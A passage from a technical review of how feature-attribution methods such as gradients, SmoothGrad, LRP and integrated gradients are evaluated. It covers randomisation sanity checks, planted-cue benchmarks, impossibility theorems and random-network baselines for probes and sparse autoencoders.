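| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

A map of random noise scored almost exactly zero, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal this kind of bug. But the scores are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the weighted mask compares a method largely with itself. An edge detector would score well with that mask, since it finds the same bamboo stalks whether or not there is a dog in front of them. The plain mask, in contrast, can score a method too low. SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad (the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image) tend to leave a few bright pixels on a dark field, which looks nothing like a uniformly filled mask even when the bright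 pixels are all in the background. Guided backpropagation scores about as well as the gradient with both masks, although it does far worse on the weight test.

There is also a dispute about whether the mask is the right answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both. Its accuracy on the background alone therefore doesn't show that it ignored the animal. They add that cutting out a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, so even a mask of the background contains the dog's outline. They object similarly to an earlier benchmark from Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which assumed that a background classifier would use a planted object whenever the object correlated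 with the label.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps help people spot wrong labels by flipping 10% of the training labels. They compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map for the same image from a network that had learned its correct label. The two maps were similar for every method, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99, so they would not help anyone spot the wrong label. This may partly be because SSIM overstates the similarity. In another of their experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits and one trained on clothes produced gradient maps for the same pictures of clothes with an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001. Also, a network that has memorised "bird" for a picture of a dog may well rely on the same pixels as one that has learned "dog", but with the opposite sign, and the gradient maps in these experiments discard the sign. Influence methods are better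 suited to finding wrong labels because they score the training examples themselves.

For their third bug, corrupted weights, they repeated the cascading test on VGG-16. The attributions from guided backpropagation and related methods again barely changed when the later layers were corrupted.

Finally, they asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Each saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend the model for sale.

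| Map shown | Normal model, median | Planted backgrounds, median | Wrong labels, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Maps should help most with the model that had planted backgrounds. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it, and with integrated gradients its median rating was the same as the normal model's. People might rely on the maps more in a task where, unlike with dogs, they could not check the predictions themselves.

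### When only the planted feature is usable

Zhou and colleagues fixed the weakness they had found by first removing the other clues to the label. They used photographs of two bird species, keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the labels are random and the species does not predict them. They then altered every image whose new label was positive, for instance by adding a watermark.

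A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% here. The chance that it scores 95% or more on the 200 test images is below one in 10⁴⁰, so a network that does must be using the alteration. The network may also recognise the negative class by the lack of a watermark, so the correct region covers every place where an alteration could have appeared, in images of both classes.

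A map's score is the share of its total absolute importance that falls inside the altered region, which should be close to 100%. The experiment used 100 ResNet-34 networks trained with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, a blurred periphery, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. About 70 passed 95% accuracy. The methods tested on those networks were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP, a method that approximates a fair division of the output among the inputs.

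None of the five methods came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% on regions that covered 40% of the image, where a map of random noise would get 40%. The average pixel inside the region therefore scored roughly three times as much as the average pixel outside it. The methods often detected a watermark that was present better than one that was absent, so they are least reliable for explaining why the network gave a negative answer. A network's dependence on the alteration rose with its accuracy during training, but only SHAP on watermarks tracked this clearly. SHAP on watermarks was also the only combination whose score rose consistently with the size of the lettering, but developers need most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

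Raising r lets the bird back in as a clue, and Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, the fair division that SHAP approximates, to work out how much credit the alteration should then get. Take r = 0.8 and a perfect classifier. Accuracy is 50% with no information, at most 80% with the bird alone, and 100% with the alteration, with or without the bird. The Shapley value averages what a clue adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

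alteration: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

bird: ½[(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

The alteration should therefore get at least 0.35/0.50 = 70% of the credit, and in general at least 1.5 − r. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as they should. Its scores for the other alterations showed no such trend, even though SHAP is built to approximate this quantity.

The demand for 100% is too strict for some of the alterations. Suppose the brightness b of a scene varies from photograph to photograph, and the positive class (y = 1) has its centre dimmed by 1. The centre then has brightness c = b − y and the surroundings have s = b. Since s − c equals y exactly, the best classifier needs both. Its gradient is 1 for the surroundings and −1 for the centre, so half of the importance correctly falls outside the altered region. Statisticians call s a suppressor, meaning a feature that carries no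 information about the label by itself but cancels noise in a feature that does. For dimming, and perhaps for blurring, a score well below 100% may therefore be faithful. Such a score is much harder to justify this way when the alteration is opaque lettering on a photograph.

Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of test on text. They randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using the articles, since the labels were random. The classifier used attention, whose weights people often read as importance scores. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs.

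The architecture probably explains this failure. The network mixed each word's vector with those of its neighbours before the attention layer, so that layer could pick up an article's information by attending to the noun beside it. The attention weights may accurately reflect what the layer combines and still be useless as scores for words.

Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better and found the articles almost perfectly. They did worse when Zhou and colleagues put informative articles in one half of the review and uninformative ones in the other. The versions trained by reinforcement learning in particular missed some of the informative articles and selected uninformative ones.

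### Does importance follow information or visibility?

A watermark is easy to see, so a method could highlight it for that reason alone. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by changing what the watermark meant during training while keeping it equally visible. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent white logo, and trained small convolutional networks in three settings:

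- Confounded: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried the logo.
- Balanced: half of each did, so the logo said nothing about the animal.
- No watermark: the networks never saw the logo in training.

In each setting, they trained five networks on each of five splits of the data. They did not include any untrained or weight-randomised networks. For comparison, they used two "explanations" that need no model: an edge detector (the Laplace filter) and the brightness of the image.

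The confounded networks did rely on the logo. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 on data like their training data to 0.79 on data where the logo was equally common in both classes. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both datasets.

If importance scores reflected information, the logo should score high in the first setting and low in the others. Clark and colleagues measured the average importance of pixels in the logo's area relative to the average pixel in the image. These are the averages for cat pictures with the logo added.

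| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (DeconvNet) | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Image brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the logo, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24 with every attribution method. Across the confounded and balanced networks, the presence of the logo in the test image explained 61–70% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the logo had been informative in training explained only 2–3%. A developer who saw the logo highlighted would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the network used it as a shortcut.

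In a second study, the researchers changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles and measured what share of the importance each method assigned to the lightness channel. For every method except deconvolution, that share followed the lightness of the test picture, regardless of what lightness had indicated in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on the test image and are largely independent of the model. The first claim is well supported for these five methods, but the second goes further than the experiment justifies. The networks that had never seen the logo produced the highest scores, so training did matter. It explained 10–33% of the variation when the balanced and no-watermark networks were compared. Those high scores may even be faithful, because the logo was disturbing the no-watermark networks' output. Their AUROC fell from 0.90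 to 0.87 when half the test images carried the logo, and to 0.85 when mostly dogs did. A map that highlights the logo would correctly show what influenced the network, and would be misleading only as a sign of what the network had learned from its training data.

The choice of methods also limits the conclusion. Integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε all multiply by the input in some form, and deconvolution and LRP-αβ are among the methods that barely react to a network's later layers. The study did not include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which did best on the randomisation tests. Multiplying by the input matters a great deal, as Clark and colleagues showed by reversing the colour code so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. This left the picture and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged, but with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the logo now lowered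 the importance of its area. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still raised it, as the edge detector did. The study also used absolute values throughout. The logo should be evidence for "dog" in a confounded network, while there is no reason for it to consistently favour either animal in a balanced one, so the signs might separate networks that the magnitudes do not.

The result also changes how to read Zhou and colleagues' test. SHAP did best there on watermarks and improved as the lettering grew, as we would expect if it favoured visible features. Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous planted cues can make a method look better than it is.

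### From planted cues to natural ones

Attribution methods can fail to locate even a conspicuous planted feature. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested them on networks with trojans, small patches that make a network give a wrong answer chosen by an attacker. Across 100 images with such patches, only occlusion consistently located the patch better than an edge detector did. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, which suits it unusually well to compact patches. According to the paper, it struggles with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

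A planted cue can also cause errors on images that lack it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network trained with a patch as a shortcut often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not show the patch because those test images did not contain it, so finding the cause required going back to the training images.

The best evidence on natural features comes from brain scans. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) used about 45,000 unaltered MRI scans and constructed the labels so that the signal lay in a known place. They took the volume of one brain structure, subtracted the part they estimated other regions could predict, and trained networks to predict the remainder. The full volume would have been unsuitable because it correlates with head size, age and the volume of other regions, so a network could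 predict it without using the structure itself. When they removed the structure from the scans, predictive performance fell to about zero.

They scored each map by the share of importance that fell inside the correct region, much as Zhou and colleagues did. Grad-CAM often missed the region. LRP with its standard rules highlighted large areas outside it, especially high-contrast ones such as the fluid-filled ventricles. SmoothGrad located the region reliably, and also did best on lesions scattered differently in each patient. On ImageNet photographs the ranking reversed. Grad-CAM and LRP scored high, and SmoothGrad scored lower. This reversal calls for some caution, because the true answer is less certain on ordinary photographs and a network may legitimately use the background. It still suggests that a method's good score on photographs is a poor guide to how well it will do on brain scans.

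Siegel and colleagues treat any importance assigned outside the target structure as an error, but it may not be one. The label is the structure's volume minus the volume predicted from the rest of the brain, so a network may need the other regions to calculate how much to subtract, just as the classifier in the dimming example needed the surroundings. Removing the structure shows that it is necessary, but not whether it is sufficient. SmoothGrad's tight maps suggest that the other regions contributed little, but SmoothGrad is one of the methods being tested.

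*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), by contrast, gives up natural images to gain control. It pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. This makes the right answer much clearer, but the task is much less like anything a hospital would use.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before explaining the real model, which means training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. The brain-scan results suggest that the dry run should use the same kind of data as the real task and a cue about as visible as the one the developer is worried about. A dry run still tests only for cues that someone has thought of, and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that the methods are poor at detecting cues the user does not already suspect.

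## What passing or failing a randomisation test shows

A failed randomisation test counts against a method only if an argument connects the failure to the method's use. For the parameter randomisation test, the argument has three premises:

1. An explanation used to debug a model must depend on what the model learned.
2. A network with random weights computes something so different that a faithful map of it should look different.
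3. The similarity measure picks up that difference.

If all three are true, a method whose maps stay the same is unfit for debugging. Nothing follows about a method whose maps change.

### Dependence on what the model learned

The test's main critics state that they do not dispute the first premise: Yona and Greenfeld (2021) in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*.

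An explanation should depend on the function a model computes, and many sets of weights produce the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a neuron's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance among the axioms for attribution methods, which means that two networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions. A method whose attributions changed when only the weights did would be defective, so a randomisation test works only if the random weights produce a relevantly different function.

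In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) randomised two ImageNet classifiers layer by layer. Accuracy fell to chance, about 0.1%, once one layer had been randomised, whether they started at the top or the bottom of the network. But a network that can no longer name an object may still respond to the same parts of the picture.

### What a randomised network still responds to

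Binder and colleagues split a network into trained lower layers φ and upper layers g, so that its output is g(φ(x)), and consider randomising only g. If φ ignores a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore give the pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. They randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and computed LRP maps for five random draws. In these maps, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed prominent, while a lake's surface and an area of grass stayed unimportant.

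Strongly activated regions also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a neuron with normally distributed random weights receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, and every large one is at least K times any small one. When the large activations' total contribution is positive, the chance that the small ones contribute more is at most

½ − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_S/n_L)).

With 10 large activations, 40 small ones and K = 5, this is ½ − arctan(2.5)/π, or about 12%. The large activations usually outweigh the small ones, even though there are four times as many small ones. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single neuron. They add that gradient × input, Shapley values and one version of LRP give larger scores to inputs that contribute more to a neuron, so maps from these methods should keep highlighting the same regions. They do not include the plain gradient, which does not multiply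 by the activation.

In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, randomising one layer may hardly change the model. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones on the three photographs they show. The LRP map also barely changed, and a faithful map should stay nearly the same when the model does. The second premise is therefore false here, but the example concerns the single-layer test and not a cascade that has destroyed the classifier.

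These arguments establish that some similarity is legitimate, but they do not justify a map that stays the same in every respect. Random weights that average zero are as likely to make a strongly activated region count against a class as for it, so a faithful signed map should change even if its outline stays the same. Binder and colleagues themselves say that the mismatch is worst when testers discard the signs. A developer who asks why the network chose "wolf" over "husky" is also asking about g.

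The case against z⁺ LRP also holds without random networks. Sixt and colleagues proved the collapse to rank one without using any, and switching the class in a trained network hardly changed the map. Leftover structure in φ explains why maps for two classes look related, but not why they are nearly identical.

Binder and colleagues suggest that randomising from the bottom up might work better, because it removes the strongly activated features first. When Hedström and colleagues tried this, every method's maps changed more than under top-down randomisation, including those of guided backpropagation and z⁺ LRP, and the differences between methods shrank. For guided backpropagation, the corrected results predict this larger change. Bottom-up randomisation checks whether a map depends on the model at all, but it cannot detect whether a method ignores the layers where the network assigns a class.

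### Redesigned tasks

A random network and a trained one may also have the same map because the picture contains only one thing to highlight. In an MNIST image the digit is the only object, so a correct map of almost any network might show it. Adebayo and colleagues made a related conjecture in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), the workshop paper that preceded their main study. They suggested that low-level features dominate the maps and that a network's architecture largely shapes those features before any training.

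Yona and Greenfeld treat the problem as confounding. The task determines which model the tester trains and also which images the tester uses, so a comparison on one kind of task mixes the model's effect on the map with the images' effect. They propose measuring

Λ(x) = Σₜ Pr(t | x) · [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)],

where E is the explanation, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test used only natural tasks, and they see no reason for that restriction.

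They built three kinds of task in which the correct region is not simply the object in the picture:

- They deleted half of the digit from half of the MNIST images and trained a network to recognise the damaged ones. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on intact digits.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to read the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network's task required.
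- They placed two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always used the label of the photograph from one fixed group of classes. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps concentrated on the espresso, while those of a random network and of one without fine-tuning covered both photographs.

In the last two tasks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both gave the right answer. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is no reason to prefer one method over the other, and that a carefully designed version may be so easy to pass that it isn't very useful.

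The evidence consists mainly of example maps judged by eye. It is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it does not show that the method responds to the later layers, because the networks compared also had different early layers. Knowing that a method responds to the model on some other task is also of little use to a developer classifying photographs that each show one centred object. The experiments give more reason to discount failed tests on MNIST than to trust guided backpropagation.

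The type of data matters too. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascading test on an Inception image classifier and on BERT, a transformer language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether a film review was positive. They used integrated gradients with and without its usual final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline.

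On images, dropping the multiplication by the input roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps, and the maps soon looked random. On text, the scores changed with or without the multiplication, and the median cosine similarity between original and randomised scores was close to zero. A word's score is a sum in which positive and negative terms largely cancel, so little of the input's structure survives. This supports the expectation that a language model's word scores would not have the outline problem seen in image maps.

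Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. Part of that difference comes from measuring similarity with SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used Spearman's rank correlation for both, the median correlation was near zero for text and images alike, whether or not the maps were multiplied by the input.

### Noise and similarity scores

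The sharpest objection to the third premise is that a meaningless map can earn an excellent score. SSIM multiplies two factors for each small window of two maps A and B. One compares their averages, and the other is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two windows, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero, so the factor is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance cannot be negative, no pair of maps gets a lower expected score than an uncorrelated pair. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for mean squared error.

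A method can pass a randomisation test even if nothing in its maps comes from the model. Suppose it returns the output of an edge detector plus fresh random noise with nine times the variance of that output. The correlation between any two of its maps for the same picture would be 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, low enough to pass easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically between neighbouring inputs that they resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this gives gradient methods an unearned advantage in the test.

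A map may also change because the random network is harder to explain. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, the squared error when attributions are used to predict how the output responds to a change in the input. For the usual form of integrated gradients, that change was the whole difference between input and baseline. On Inception, its infidelity rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million after they randomised the top few blocks. Much of that rise may come from larger outputs, since squaring magnifies any change of scale. But they also blame noisier gradients, which make the numerical integral less accurate, so some of the change in the map may be calculation error.

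Binder and colleagues began looking into noise because the test's ranking disagreed with one based on occlusion. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they replaced the 30 patches that a map scored highest with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the class score fell. It fell further for patches chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than for those chosen by the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients, but the randomisation test ranked the second group higher.

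This disagreement doesn't show which ranking is wrong. Blurring produces unnatural images, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, and altering the patches another way would give different results. A map that merely locates the object could also do well, because blurring the only object in a photograph probably lowers the score of its class whatever evidence the network used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines three measures of faithfulness and proves that each can rank explanations differently from the other two.

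Similarity scores can also make a changed map look unchanged. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that a vision transformer's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its fully randomised version. But the rank correlation between the two maps was negative, and their top tenths of patches overlapped by 0.109, against 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values. Two unrelated maps, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.2²) = 0.96.

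Integrated gradients has been the most contested case of this kind. Sundararajan and Taly replied to the workshop paper in *A Note about* (2018), where they printed the sum of the raw scores beneath each map. Because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, this sum tracks the change in the network's output even when the digit in the heatmap looks the same. Binder and colleagues cite the reply as evidence that the method passes the test when testers keep the signs of the scores.

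Recent papers still choose different measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested a variant of LRP. It reports similarities of about 0.99 by HOG and 1.00 by Spearman's correlation, but only 0.45 to 0.56 by SSIM, so whether the maps changed considerably or hardly at all depends on the measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism but keeps Spearman's correlation, to which their proof also applies. It also assigns a similarity of zero to constant maps, which LIME and a version of SHAP produced on a fully randomised ResNet-50 whose output no longer depended on the regions being tested. A constant map is faithful to that network, but it needed this scoring convention to count as a change.

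### Two repaired versions of the test

Hedström and colleagues propose two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One, Smooth MPRT, reduces the noise in the maps before comparing them. It adds random noise to each of 50 copies of the image, averages the 50 maps for the trained network, does the same for the randomised network, and compares the two averages. Scores changed little with more than 50 copies.

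On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look much less sensitive to randomisation, while guided backpropagation and z⁺ LRP scored about the same. This supports Binder and colleagues' explanation, but the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. By this measure, the noise that averaging can remove accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

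Efficient MPRT compares the entropies of the maps instead of comparing the maps directly. It sorts each map's pixel scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the histogram, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The test's score is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation, (ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained. For example, with four bins, a trained network's map with 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.33. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly over the four bins, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. The idea is that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly.

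Rankings changed considerably. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. Purely random attributions should always come last. They scored lower than in the original test, but still beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP in some settings.

The entropy measure also has a weakness, because a histogram does not record where the pixels are. If randomisation moved all the importance from the bird to the sky without changing the distribution of values, the score would be zero, the same as if the map had not changed. Efficient MPRT therefore can't replace a comparison of maps when location matters.

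Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test's scores and rankings should stay stable after a slight perturbation of the input or the network, and change after a severe one. They combined these properties into a reliability score from 0 to 1 for each of 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods. The averages were 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient version. In every combination, at least one of the two newer versions scored higher than the original, though often by less than the variation between runs.

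All the methods they tested changed to some degree under randomisation, so they conclude that all of them pass if the test is pass-or-fail. Binder and colleagues likewise want to keep the test binary and stop using it to rank methods. That avoids false precision, but if any change counts as a pass, the test excludes almost no methods.

### What a pass leaves open

Researchers can also modify a method so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes scores for every label, not just the chosen one, and sets a pixel to zero when comparing its scores suggests that it is irrelevant. With this change, gradient × input and LRP pass both randomisation tests. The change may improve the maps, but passing the tests doesn't show that it does. Randomising the weights changes how the labels' scores compare at each pixel, so different pixels would be set to zero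 even if the input still dominated the underlying scores.

A method that depends on the model may still not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Complete means what it did earlier, except that the average output over a set of baselines replaces the output on a single baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

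The theorem concerns how the output responds when one feature changes within some neighbourhood of the input. Its two main conditions are that the baseline puts some weight outside that neighbourhood, and that the possible models include ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside it with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Under these conditions, if any rule uses the attribution to choose between any two local behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls", its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is what a coin toss achieves.

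A model with one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the user wants to know what the model does for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. Any method that satisfies completeness must give an attribution of f(1) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Behaviour near 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | Rises | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | Falls | 1 |
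| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flat | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | Rises | 0 |

If straight lines join these points, A, B and C have the same attribution, but a small increase in the input affects their outputs in three different ways. A and D are identical near the input but have different attributions. If the input were an applicant's income and the output a loan score, the applicant could not learn from an attribution of 1 whether earning slightly more would raise the score. Integrated gradients can still pass a randomisation test on such models, because randomising the weights changes f(1) − f(0).

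The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might avoid worst-case models in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for simple families of curves, with suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 equally likely. The curve rises at 1 if a > 0.5, but the attribution is 0.36a − 1, which is positive only if a > 2.78. The signs of the slope and the attribution therefore differ for about 31% of the curves.

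They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether the output would rise or whether the feature mattered much. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods because the experiments tested single pixels, whereas people usually read an attribution map by region.

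The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to tell whether a 5% change to a ten-pixel watermark can shift the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of evaluations needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features.

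The theorem shows that its two axioms can't be relied on to answer local questions. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but integrated gradients satisfies both axioms. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is closer to their description. It gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because several equally good models can rank the features differently, which is a separate problem from what an attribution reveals about one model.

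### What each side can still claim

Defenders of the randomisation tests can still reject guided backpropagation and z⁺ LRP as explanations of why a network chose one class over another. Even if the objections about tasks, leftover activations and noise are right, the maps from these methods do not depend on the later layers. There is also evidence from switching classes in a trained network, which involves no random weights. Defenders can also dismiss a pleasing map from an untested method, because the tests have shown that a map's appearance proves little.

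The critics can claim that a similarity score does not measure quality. The score depends on the similarity measure, the order of randomisation, the task and the amount of noise, so the gradient's low scores do not make it the better explanation. The critics can also defend integrated gradients against the charge that it ignores the model, although its heatmaps may still mislead someone who looks only at the outline. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) goes well beyond the evidence when it cites Adebayo and colleagues and Bilodeau and colleagues, among others, for the claim that earlier methods "completely fail basic tests for usefulness to humans". The original randomisation tests and the impossibility theorem involved no users, and neither ruled out the plain gradient.

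Binder and colleagues suggest counting changes only at pixels that the unrandomised layers respond to, and excluding whatever passes through skip connections. They concede that this would require a different test for each architecture. Switching the class in a trained network is simpler and avoids the dispute over what a random network computes. It still needs a similarity measure and a threshold for how much two maps should differ when both classes depend on the same part of the picture.

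## Random networks as a baseline for probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes and sparse autoencoders analyze a network's internal activations instead of scoring its inputs. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive, from the activations in one layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. Running either method on a random network shows how much it would find if the model had learned nothing, as with saliency maps.

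### The random network as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests a BERT model whose weights are all random. It runs the model on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averages each layer's activations over the words of each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with the reviews' sentiment at the 5% level. Correcting for the number of tests should remove those correlations. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen, which is harder to dismiss.

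The probe probably works because a random BERT still gives every word its own fixed vector. A linear probe with weights v, applied to the average of n word vectors e₁, …, eₙ, gives the score (1/n) Σ v·eᵢ, which is a weighted word count. Training chooses v so that "wonderful" raises the score and "dreadful" lowers it. The random layers above the word vectors degrade this information but don't erase it.

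The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with random ones instead of with random guessing:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the probe's accuracy on unseen sentences, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Build B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run the whole method again on each of them, including training a new probe.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

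If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. Testing many layers requires more random networks. For twelve layers, the simplest correction divides the threshold by twelve, so at least 239 are needed for any layer to pass. The paper's claim that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain when all the weights are random is too strong, because up to one random network in twenty will still pass at a 5% threshold.

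The researchers applied the test to two probing tasks on BERT, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, they trained probes on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks, although the gap widened in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

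These results show that a probe beating random guessing is poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it, since a linear probe on averaged activations is a weak test and a bigger sample might have separated the trained layers from the random ones.

### What training added

A good score on a random network can reflect information that is really there. "The" is nearly always an article, so a probe that recognises the word's vector can tag it correctly whatever the layers above have learned. The mistake is to credit that information to training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and treats the trained model's gain over the random one as the quantity of interest.

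The size of that increment depends on which parts the tester randomises. In a third experiment, the researchers used a probe on Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They randomised the transformer layers but kept the trained word vectors. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so the probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. Even a modest gain can produce a figure that large if the random networks barely differ from one another.

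This baseline keeps the trained word vectors, so comparing the trained model with it measures what the layers above them add. The comparison leaves out any geographic information the word vectors picked up in training, so it would understate what the whole model learned.

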